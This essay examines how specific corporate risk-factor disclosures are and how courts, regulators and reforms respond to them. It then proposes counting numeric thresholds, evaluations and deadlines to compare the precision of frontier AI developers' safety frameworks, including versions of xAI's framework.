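Suppose Williams Controls forecasts sales of $80 million but sells only $60 million because Volvo stops ordering. Shareholders who bought because of the forecast may sue. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection from liability in such cases through a safe harbour. It covers forecasts accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ. Since 2005, Item 1A has been the main place for these warnings.

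The safe harbour is valuable because it can end a lawsuit early. If the warnings are good enough, a judge will typically dismiss the claim without asking what the managers knew or believed when they made the forecast. Otherwise, the company has to rely on a weaker protection that depends on the managers' state of mind. Relying on it can lead to discovery, the expensive stage of a lawsuit in which the company has to hand over documents.

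Officially, vague warnings don't qualify. Congress did not define "meaningful", but the report accompanying the act ruled out boilerplate. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a law firm article, says it is well settled that warnings that would fit any company are insufficient.

Generic wording doesn't always protect a company in court. Faruqi & Faruqi, another law firm, describes a case in which investors sued M&T Bank over what it had told them before a merger. The bank knew that regulators would examine its compliance programme and that a bad result could end the merger, but it described this risk only in general terms. A federal appeals court held that the bank had "offered breadth where depth is required". The case concerned the duty to disclose risks before a merger, not the safe harbour for forecasts.

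Even so, a broad warning covers more of what might go wrong. If Williams had warned only about losing Volvo, the warning would not have covered the loss of Paccar, another of its five customers. A warning about "any significant customer" covers both. A partner at a US law firm said companies include boilerplate to make their risk factors "as all-encompassing as possible".

In principle, a company can have both kinds of protection. Williams named its customers and added that losing any significant one would hurt its revenues. Specific wording narrows a warning only if it replaces the general wording. But names could hurt a company in court if they led a judge to ask why it had named one customer or regulator and left out another.

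### How judges ruled

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, by the accounting researchers Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu, tested whether vague risk factors do better in court. They first read over 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 on companies' requests to dismiss lawsuits about forecasts. In more than 80 percent of the opinions, the judge ruled explicitly on whether the company's warnings were adequate.

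The judges' reasons help explain why broad warnings might help companies in court. Judges who found warnings inadequate most often said the company had left out an important risk. Those who found them adequate usually did so just because the company had warned of risks that could change its results. One judge approved of Motorola's risk factors partly because they ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording an appeals court had already approved.

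For the statistical test, Cazier and colleagues used 144 lawsuits with explicit rulings from 2006 to 2015, and the 231 annual reports the companies filed in the periods covered by the suits. They again compared each company's specificity with that of its most similar peer, and allowed for differences in risk, industry, year, region and the topics of the risk factors.

Judges were less likely to rule a company's warnings inadequate when its risk factors were vaguer. Moving from the first quartile of vagueness (more specific than three-quarters of the texts) to the third (vaguer than three-quarters) lowered the chance of such a ruling by 13.7 percent, which probably means percentage points, since the figure is a marginal effect. Moving from the first to the third quartile of length lowered it by 7.6 percent. Standardised wording made no significant difference. These rulings matter because judges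 were significantly less likely to dismiss a lawsuit when they found the warnings inadequate.

The result came mainly from proper nouns (the names of people, places and organisations) rather than from amounts and dates. Hope and colleagues found the reverse for stock prices, which moved with amounts and dates but not clearly with names. If both findings are right, a company could give investors most of the benefit of specificity, at little extra legal risk, by adding amounts and dates and leaving out names. But in both studies, the comparison of names with numbers was only an additional test.

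Cazier and colleagues warn that the relation may not be causal. Vague risk factors may be better in ways the researchers didn't measure, and judges may have responded to those. A company's circumstances could also affect both the text and the ruling. For example, a company already in trouble with a regulator is likely to name that regulator in its risk factors, and its managers may find it harder to persuade a judge that they gave fair warning. The sample also contains fewer rulings than reports, because several reports can belong to the same lawsuit. And it includes only companies that investors sued, so it can't show whether specific wording affects the chance of being sued.

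The figures above come from a 2018 working paper. The version published in 2021 reaches the same general conclusion, that judges and regulators are less likely to object to long, boilerplate risk factors. It also finds that after a judge rules a company's wording adequate, others in the industry borrow that wording more often, and that judges' rulings prompt those companies to write longer risk factors.

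### More facts, more lawsuits

The closest evidence on whether specific wording attracts lawsuits is about statements of fact rather than names. Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, trained a language model to classify sentences as fact or opinion and applied it to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021. They counted sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions, because US courts generally treat such sentences as statements about the future that can't support a lawsuit.

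One study compared each company with itself from year to year. When the proportion of factual sentences in a company's risk factors rose by one standard deviation more than usual, its shares gained about 0.37 percentage points more than the market over the month after the filing. On a $50 share, that is about 19 cents. But the chance that investors would sue the company within two years also rose, by about half a percentage point. Companies therefore seem to face a trade-off between a higher share price and a greater risk of being sued, which shareholders may weigh differently from the lawyers who have to defend the company.

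Whether a sentence is factual is only loosely related to how specific it is. One of the study's examples of a factual sentence, "Some open source software mimics the features and functionality of our products", contains no entities. A sentence such as "We could lose our contract with Ford in March" has two entities but would count as an opinion. The increase in lawsuits may also come from the events being disclosed. A company that has just had a data breach can state it as a fact, and investors may sue over the breach however the risk factors are worded.

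Other evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't simply make companies vague. In the regression by Hope and colleagues, companies in industries where lawsuits are common had slightly more specific risk factors, though the difference was not statistically significant. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more risk factors, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The study didn't measure specificity, but a company relying only on boilerplate for protection would have little reason to keep rewriting it. Perhaps the threat of lawsuits makes companies write their warnings more carefully but also avoid particular names.

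### What draws a letter from the SEC

The SEC's reviewers can push companies in the opposite direction from the courts, toward more specific disclosure, as Decker did when he objected to Eagle's pension sentence. When Cazier and colleagues read 200 letters about risk factors, lack of specificity was the most common complaint. Yet vague filings were not clearly more likely to receive a letter.

This part of the study covered 33,725 annual filings from 2005 to 2015, of which 1,607 (4.8 percent) led to a letter about risk factors. Tested alone, vaguer text was associated with slightly fewer letters, but significant only at the 10 percent level. When the analysis also included standardisation, which is how closely the text resembled the risk factors of other companies in the industry, specificity made no significant difference, but companies with more standardised wording received fewer letters.

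The effect was small. Moving from the first to the third quartile of standardisation lowered the chance of a letter by about 0.5 percent. If that means percentage points, a typical chance of 4.8 percent would fall to 4.3 percent. The result was similar among companies that had received a letter on some subject that year, and whose filings the SEC had therefore looked at. Wording common to companies in all industries had no effect.

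The likely explanation is how the SEC organises its reviews. Its staff specialise by industry, so they read many similar filings and notice the one that looks different. They ask for more detail only after a filing stands out in this way. A company that copies its competitors may therefore avoid attention, even if a reviewer who read its text closely would find it too generic.

A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that the firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comments, which it uses to help clients draft their own text and to estimate how likely a client is to receive an SEC comment letter. Companies also copied one another widely during the pandemic. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* describes a study of 3,000 companies' filings from 2020 to 2023 by four law professors, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard. They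 found that companies copied the first Covid-19 risk factors, a pattern they call "follow the leader". Covid was new to every company in early 2020, so the wording can't have been a habit left over from earlier years.

SEC letters also tend to make risk factors longer. In the 200 letters, the SEC asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. In 40 letters, it asked companies to remove qualifying language, the phrases that soften a warning.

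None of these studies measures whether a company's specificity score rises after it gets a letter. Eagle's pension passage still scored 0 afterwards, but Eagle gave exact limits when the SEC asked about its loan covenants. One exchange proves little, but it may be easier to get a figure by asking about a particular contract than to get a specific description by asking for one.

### Compulsory text and the decline of specificity

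If companies gain little from being specific, a rule that requires more disclosure may mostly add vague text. The long-run trend in US annual reports fits this. Dyer and colleagues found that the specificity of the whole 10-K fell by 0.74 entities per 1,000 words a year from 1996 to 2013, after controlling for company size, debt, age, losses and other characteristics. That adds up to a fall of about 12.5 over 17 years, compared with an average of 52 for the period.

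The median 10-K also grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. If specificity fell from about 58 entities per 1,000 words to about 46, as the average and the trend suggest, the number of entities in a typical report still rose from about 1,300 to about 2,300.

To find out what companies had added, Dyer and colleagues used a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. Three of the 150 topics it identified accounted for virtually all the growth. Each of the three was linked to a new rule and was far less specific than the rest of the report.

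| Topic | Growth in median length | Entities per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated market values of assets | 4,300 words | 19 |
| Controls on financial reporting | 2,200 words | 26 |
| Risk factors | 2,100 words | 14 |
| Whole report, for comparison | | 51 |

If a report of 23,000 words with 58 entities per 1,000 words gained the three blocks in the table and lost nothing, its score would fall to about 47. Real reports grew in other ways too, so the three topics probably contributed less to the decline than this calculation suggests. But when Dyer and colleagues removed the paragraphs on each topic and recalculated the scores, they found that all three had contributed.

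The figure of 14 for risk factors is for a topic that is not the same as Item 1A. The model assigned each paragraph in the 10-K to the topic that best matched its words, and the risk-factor topic is made up of words such as "adversely", "future" and "ability". A paragraph in Item 1A about polluted soil in Portland would probably go to a different topic. The risk-factor topic therefore collects the most generic warnings, so its low score partly reflects how the model sorts text. This may also be one reason the figure is so much lower than the 0.054 that Hope and colleagues found for Item 1A.

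Dyer and colleagues also compared the fifth of companies with the most volatile share prices with the fifth with the least volatile. Before 2005, when discussing risks in annual reports was voluntary, the riskier companies already wrote a good deal about theirs. After the SEC made risk factors compulsory, the safer companies increased their disclosures the most, and their text was less specific, harder to read and more repetitive. They had less to warn about but still had to fill the section. This is a simpler explanation than secrecy or fear of lawsuits, and it accounts for some vagueness that they can't explain.

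Companies might still have written more about risk without the rule. To check this, Dyer and colleagues applied the topic model to 16,038 annual reports from outside the United States, where the SEC's risk-factor rule did not apply. They found almost no text on the risk-factor topic in those reports, and no increase after 2005. This suggests that the rule caused the growth. However, the model had learned the topic from American filings, so it may have missed foreign companies' discussions of risk if they used different words.

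The trend continued after 2013. In the reports that Badawi and Baker studied, the risk factors grew from an average of 4,518 words in 2007 to 16,142 in 2021, and the share of factual sentences fell from 56 to 48 percent. Their sample more than doubled in that time, so some of the change may come from companies that joined it.

### Japan asks for specific descriptions

In 2019, Japan's Financial Services Agency went further than the SEC had in 2005 and revised its disclosure rules to require specific descriptions of risks, in plain language, that fitted the company's strategy. Critics had complained that Japanese companies' risk sections were generic, hardly changed from year to year and had little to do with their strategies. The agency set out principles and left the details to the companies.

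Aikawa and Yoshida compared the risk sections of the same 1,977 companies before and after the reform, using 19,770 annual reports. They excluded 2019 because companies might have made one-off changes that year.

| Measure | 2015–2018 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length in characters | 2,100 | 3,450 |
| Specificity score | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Share of text in sentences with widely used phrases | 33% | 33% |
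| Similarity to the previous year's text (1 = identical) | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| Overlap with the strategy section (1 = same vocabulary) | 0.213 | 0.268 |

The companies clearly responded to the reform. They wrote about 63 percent more, revised more of the old text and used more of the vocabulary of their strategy sections. But the specificity score fell by about a tenth, even though the agency had asked for specific descriptions, among other things. The decline was highly statistically significant, but at 0.13 standard deviations it was small compared with the differences between companies.

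Scores near the top of the range also fell most, while length grew most among companies that had written very little. Aikawa and Yoshida conclude that the steepest declines came from companies that used to give a lot of detail. But they compared the range of scores before and after the reform rather than following each company, so their results show only that very high scores became rarer.

A falling score can have a benign explanation, because the score measures how densely names, numbers and dates appear in the text. A company that listed its plants and their locations in a few lines would have a very high score. If it then added a page on what an earthquake would do to its supply chain, the score would fall even though the section had become more informative.

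The averages give this some support. If the companies had added 63 percent more text with no entities in it, the score would have fallen to about 0.034. The actual score of 0.049 implies that the number of specific words rose by about 45 percent, and that the added text had a score of about 0.04. The added text was less specific than the old text, but it still contained a fair number of specific words.

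But dilution doesn't seem to explain the overall decline. If it did, the companies that added the most text should have lost the most specificity. Instead, companies that added more text tended to have slightly smaller declines or larger gains in their scores, with a correlation of 0.18 between the change in length and the change in score. That correlation is weak, and dilution could still explain what happened at some companies.

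The study also cannot show that the reform caused the decline. The new rules applied to all the companies, so there was no comparison group of Japanese companies still under the old rules. The years after the reform also overlap with the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave companies everywhere a reason to add similar paragraphs about infection, lockdowns and weak demand. Aikawa and Yoshida point out that length and rewriting changed sharply as early as 2019, which suggests that the reform affected those two measures, but they make no such argument for specificity. The safest conclusion is that the average score did not rise after the reform asked for specific descriptions, though what the score would have been without the reform is uncertain.

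### The SEC tries again

The SEC amended its risk-factor rules in 2020 because the sections had become "increasingly lengthy and generic", in the words of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021). Companies must now add a two-page summary if the section is longer than 15 pages, which gives them a reason to shorten it but not to include names or figures.

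The accounting firm Deloitte and a research institute at the University of Southern California have reviewed the risk factors of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, every year since the change. Their results suggest that it did not even shorten the sections. *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reported that length rose after the amendments and then levelled off in the third year. The fourth review found that disclosure was still becoming more extensive, according to a summary from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

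The reviews measure how much companies write, not how specific it is. The closest available measure of specificity is the share of factual sentences in Badawi and Baker's data. That share fell from 48.9 percent in 2020 to 48.3 percent in 2021, about as fast as it had been falling in the years before the amendments.

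## What could be counted in an AI safety policy?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main safety frameworks of two leading AI developers, contain ten capability thresholds between them. Only two set a number for a model to reach, while the other eight describe in words what a model could do or help someone do. Counting names, amounts and dates would therefore miss most of the commitments in these policies and include many details that aren't part of any commitment. A more useful count would cover numeric thresholds, tests that an outsider could rerun, and deadlines.

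### From numbers to descriptions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the policies of twelve developers in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developers include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as smaller companies such as Magic and Cohere. A typical policy covers a few areas of severe risk and sets thresholds within them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, addresses chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

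The wording of thresholds varies widely. The examples below run roughly from the most numeric to the least. The last comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability.

| Developer | What the threshold covers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI that improves itself, Critical level | A new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of similar progress in 2024 |
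| Anthropic | Automated research | "double the rate of progress", or replacing research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5" |
| OpenAI | AI that improves itself, High level | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, High level | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
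| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds | May draw on "evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information" |

OpenAI says a model has reached the Critical level if AI speeds up research so much that an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A model can also reach the level by becoming a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no number.

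Anthropic's doubling is easy to misread. It means as much progress in one year as would normally take two, and progress in AI multiplies from year to year. If *g* is the factor by which progress multiplies in a normal year, then

$$\text{progress in one year at double the rate} = g \times g = g^2$$

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. Together these give a factor of 9, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup. A year at double the rate would give a factor of 81, whereas a reader who doubled the 9 would expect 18.

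Anthropic must also make several judgements itself to apply the number. It compares the pace both with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. It also judges whether automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling. The policy doesn't say which index of progress Anthropic will use.

Reaching the two numbers has different consequences. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic lists measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and outside review of its public risk reports. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic keeps these plans separate from its recommendations for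 the whole industry, because it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

### A threshold without a number can still take effect

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply one of its descriptive thresholds. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework gives no number for "many".

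OpenAI determined on 7 August that its model Astra might have reached this level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that after more evaluations, the company now believed Astra met the threshold. The decision took over three weeks and relied on judgement, but the threshold led to action, even though a tally of numbers would not have counted it.

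The August announcement also contains more exact operational details than the thresholds do. OpenAI wrote that it expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. None of this would appear in a count limited to the company's safety framework, so anyone comparing developers has to decide which documents to include.

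### Few named tests, more deadlines

Safety frameworks rely heavily on evaluations but often don't identify them. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast for the company to give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The main text of its policy doesn't name any capability tests. Google DeepMind refers to "early warning evaluations", which may include automated benchmarks.

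OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It refers to a "suite of scalable evaluations" and performance levels that OpenAI has set in advance, but it doesn't name the tests or state the levels. Details of the assessments appear in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A developer may therefore disclose tests elsewhere that its policy doesn't name, but a reader can't use such a policy to tell in advance which result would trigger action.

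Developers have good reasons not to choose a test years ahead, because models may soon get nearly every question right or the test may turn out to measure the wrong skill. But if a developer chooses the test after building the model, outsiders have to trust that it didn't choose an easy one.

Deadlines are more common. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI will assess its governance framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes within 30 days. Google DeepMind sets no deadline, saying only that it will review its framework "periodically".

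### What the law requires

Developers wrote the early frameworks voluntarily. Such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The thresholds don't have to be numeric or measurable, so developers can comply by describing them in words. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended act also appears to let developers choose the form of their thresholds.

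The EU Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter. Its safety chapter calls for levels of risk defined by what a model can do, and requires these levels to be measurable. It doesn't require a number, and a test with a clear pass or fail could also make a level measurable.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code, and the result shows that the word "measurable" may make little difference. The framework divides cyber capabilities into three tiers and calls them "measurable thresholds". The second tier is a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and the third repeats the description of the Critical level that OpenAI applied to Astra. For neither tier does OpenAI specify how much uplift is substantial or how many systems a model must break into. The tiers for chemical and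 biological weapons also contain no number except the year 2021. OpenAI may use measurable versions internally, but a reader of the policy can't check them.

OpenAI's older framework, which it wrote for itself, has only one numeric capability threshold, progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The newer framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, omits this threshold. Its top tier for loss of control describes a model that is "superior to the most expert humans" in most complex projects.

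Some of the figures in these policies also come from the law. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These limits match California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so any developer under that law could include them. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the legal definition in a separate document. A count of amounts would therefore rank OpenAI's text higher, although both companies face the same definition.

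### Three separate tallies

Each of the three tallies proposed here counts one kind of commitment that an outsider could later compare with what the developer did.

| Tally | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric thresholds | A number, together with what it measures and what the developer will do when a model reaches it | Definitions of harm, baseline years and numbers that only illustrate a point |
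| Evaluations | A test that an outsider could obtain, run and score in the same way | "Red-teaming" or "expert review" in general, and certificates for office or data security |
| Deadlines | A time limit or interval for something the developer has to do | Publication dates, "promptly", "periodically" and deadlines for other people |

Two further rules make the total harder to inflate. Each commitment counts once, however often the document repeats it. Its wording must also be firm, so "we will publish within 30 days" counts but "we aim to publish within 30 days" doesn't. A threshold and its action can be in different parts of the document, because policies often set them out in separate columns or sections.

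A numeric threshold counts even if the policy gives no method for measuring it, because the evaluation tally covers measurement. Anthropic's doubling counts as a threshold but not as an evaluation. Combining the tallies into one total would hide this gap. Ten deadlines would also give the same total as ten thresholds, although a policy with only deadlines might require little more than regular paperwork.

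The counts aren't divided by the number of words, so a developer can't improve its result by deleting explanation. A long policy has more room for commitments, but padding and repetition don't raise the counts.

By a hand count, the main text of Anthropic's policy and the whole of OpenAI's governance framework give these results:

| Document | Numeric thresholds | Evaluations | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
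| Anthropic's policy, without appendices | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI's governance framework | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Anthropic's two numeric thresholds are the doubling and the factor of 5. They are alternative ways to reach the same capability threshold, so another reader might reasonably count them as one. Anthropic's deadlines include quarterly updates to the board about breaches of the policy and a roughly yearly outside check on whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic will also ask external reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days, but this doesn't count because the time limit applies to the reviewers.

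All three of OpenAI's deadlines seem to come from the laws the framework addresses. SB 53, for example, requires a yearly review and gives developers 30 days to publish material changes. Deadlines that the law imposes on every large developer are easy to check but don't distinguish one policy from another, so a careful count would list them separately. Counting the older Preparedness Framework as well would give OpenAI at least one numeric threshold.

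Some precise, checkable commitments don't fit any of the three tallies. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which isn't a capability threshold. Policies also refer to security standards from RAND, a research institute. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company's new standard for misuse risks builds on RAND's Security Level 2. An outside auditor would probably find that reference more useful than many deadlines.

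### Two passages of the same length

Two passages, chosen as extreme examples, show how the tallies differ from a score based on the seven classes that the Stanford software labels. One is the first two sentences of Anthropic's footnote explaining what it means by double the rate of progress. The other is the passage where OpenAI states which of its companies are responsible for complying with which law.

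| | Anthropic on doubling | OpenAI on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 57 | 58 |
| Entities in the seven classes | 0 | 8 |
| Specificity score | 0 | 8/58 = 0.14 |
| Numeric thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0 |
| Deadlines | 0 | 0 |

The eight entities in OpenAI's passage are OpenAI OpCo LLC, OpenAI Ireland Limited (twice), OpenAI, the United States and the EU (three times). The passage scores more than twice the average that Hope and colleagues found for Item 1A, even though they removed stop words, which raised their average. But the passage doesn't commit OpenAI to do anything at a particular capability level or by a particular time.

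Anthropic's passage contains the multiples 3, 3, 9 and 81, which the software should ignore, like the bare ratios in Eagle's loan covenants. If durations counted, as they did in the instructions that Boustanifar and Mansouri gave to language models, "one year" and "two years" would raise the score to 2/57, or 0.04, although both only define the rate and neither is a deadline.

Software with a class for numbers might catch the multiples, but it would then count four items where Anthropic sets one threshold. It would also count figures unrelated to safety. OpenAI's governance framework mentions "27/7/365" incident response, presumably a slip for 24/7, and lists four numbered security standards in a single sentence. The standards indicate how OpenAI protects its data, but they don't test what its models can do.

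The sentence that states OpenAI's numeric threshold for self-improvement shows the problem. The software should find three entities in it, "OpenAI" twice and "2024" once. "1/5th", which sets the limit, belongs to none of the seven classes. Deleting it would remove the threshold and slightly raise the score by shortening the sentence.

Hope and colleagues designed the specificity score to find text that other companies could not have written, and by that standard it gets the two passages right. Only OpenAI could have written the passage about its Irish subsidiary, whereas any developer could adopt Anthropic's definition of doubling word for word. But a reader of a safety policy mainly wants to know what would count as breaking it. A threshold that every developer copied could still be precise, and it would make the developers easier to compare.

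The accounting researchers behind the specificity score applied it to company filings, not safety frameworks. METR's comparison of the twelve policies is closer to the three tallies, since it looks for shared elements such as capability thresholds. But a policy can contain an element without being precise about it. The descriptions that OpenAI applied to Astra and the fifth of the time that progress took in 2024 are both capability thresholds, and only one of them has a number. (Experts have also graded safety frameworks by judgement, and the next section compares such grades with counts.)

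### AI risks in ordinary annual reports

Companies that use AI but don't develop advanced models also write about its risks, but rarely in much detail. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK companies listed in London in *The AI Risk Observatory*. British law requires companies to describe their main risks in these reports, and non-binding official guidance says the descriptions should be specific to the company.

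A program searched the reports for AI terms and extracted 24,189 passages with the surrounding paragraphs. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled each passage, for example as describing a risk or the company's own use of AI, and graded how substantive it was. The table shows Jaworski and Sutton's examples of the three grades, with specificity scores calculated by hand from all the words.

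| Grade | Example | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | 0/11 = 0 |
| Moderate | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | 0/7 = 0 |
| Substantive | A company set aside £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU AI Act by a stated quarter | 3/19 = 0.16 |

The score distinguishes the substantive example from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish the moderate example from the boilerplate one. This matters because Jaworski and Sutton classified 78.5 percent of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 as moderate, about 11 percent as boilerplate and 10.4 percent as substantive. A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it.

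Mentions of AI risk have grown very quickly, and substantive disclosure has remained rare.

| Year | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports with substantive AI-risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The gap between the two columns is growing because far more companies now write about AI risk, not because the typical disclosure got vaguer. The mixture of grades is about the same as before, and since 2023 about a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk have been substantive.

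The 4.3 percent figure probably understates how many reports contain some substantive detail. Each report gets the grade most common among its passages on AI risk, so a report with one detailed passage and three moderate ones counts as moderate. An investor who cared about the risk in the detailed passage might still find that report useful.

Names can raise these grades just as they raise a specificity score. Among reports that mentioned an outside supplier of AI, 64.5 percent got the top grade. Jaworski and Sutton point out that this is partly because naming a system meets one of the criteria for that grade, and passages about suppliers usually name a system. A report could say "We use Microsoft's AI tools" without telling the reader what could go wrong.

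The labels are more dependable than the grades. In a check against 474 passages labelled by hand, the model found 97 percent of those about AI risk, and it was right about 82 percent of the passages it labelled as risk. However, only one person did the hand labelling, and the final labels were settled after a review of every disagreement with the model, which may have inflated the agreement. The passages also came from large companies, so the check is weak evidence about small ones. Jaworski and Sutton treat the grades as approximate because the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

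Company size and listing rules seem to affect whether companies mention AI risk. In 2025, AI risk appeared in 68.6 percent of reports from the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London exchange. The figure was 6.4 percent on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules.

American filings show a similar pattern. Jaworski and Sutton cite a study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues of over 30,000 filings, which found that mentions of AI risk grew steeply while descriptions of what companies were doing to reduce it remained generic.

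Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons why British reports lack detail. Companies may not yet have developed ways to manage AI risks, or they may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. They may also fear that details would expose them to lawsuits or put investors off. A new provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code could encourage more concrete statements. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards of companies that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The provision doesn't require them to describe AI risks more specifically, and it doesn't apply to companies on AIM.

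## Would such counts track how precise an AI safety policy is?

A commitment in a safety framework is precise if an outsider could tell that the developer had broken it. The outsider can read what the developer publishes and use the models it releases, but can't see inside the company. Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months is precise by this definition, because an outsider can check the dates. Google DeepMind's promise to review its framework "periodically" is not precise, because it doesn't say how often.

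A policy can be precise without being strict. A promise to test models once every ten years would be precise but almost worthless. Precision can still have legal consequences. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

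The tallies of numeric thresholds, evaluations and deadlines only partly match this definition. Even a deadline can be impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds a new risk in a model it uses internally, but only Anthropic knows when those 30 days begin.

### What a count does well

Counting takes little work compared with grading. Stelling and colleagues at the research non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers, which total a little over 100 pages. One careful reader could probably count the names, numbers and dates in them in a few days. The grading took four researchers and produced more than 100,000 words of explanation and advice.

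A count is also easy to repeat and to dispute. The person counting can publish the passages they counted, and a reader who disagrees with one can remove it and recount. The most promising use is to compare a framework with its earlier versions, because the developer and the subject stay the same.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, is a good test case because it has set numeric limits on benchmark scores, which few developers do. (The company now goes by a new name, as in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).) The first version of its framework was a draft that xAI (2025) published in February 2025. The finished *Risk Management Framework* from xAI (2025) followed in August, and xAI (2025) revised it on 30 December to comply with California's law. The version from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. A hand count gives these results:

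| Version | Numeric thresholds | Evaluations | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | 0, plus 11 example figures | 0, plus 6 named tests it intended to use | 0, plus 1 it planned to meet |
| August 2025 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The August version had two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The December revision kept both limits, but the June version removed them, along with the name of every AI benchmark. xAI now writes that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" to measure whether its models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It also mentions "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but doesn't say what they are.

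Anyone repeating the count in July 2026 would have noticed the change at once. But the specificity score would not have reflected the loss of the limits, because "1 out of 20" and "1 out of 2", like OpenAI's "1/5th", belong to none of the seven classes.

xAI gave no reason for dropping the limits. It wrote only that its approach may change as it gains experience with its models. California's law doesn't explain the deletion, since the December version complied with that law, according to xAI, and kept both limits. The June version borrows many terms from the EU Code of Practice, but the Code asks for measurable levels of risk, so that doesn't explain it either. xAI may still apply the limits internally, where no outsider can check them.

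Meanwhile, the number of deadlines rose, so a single total would have hidden some of the loss. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and a yearly review of its security goal, and it kept the annual review of outside standards that it introduced in December.

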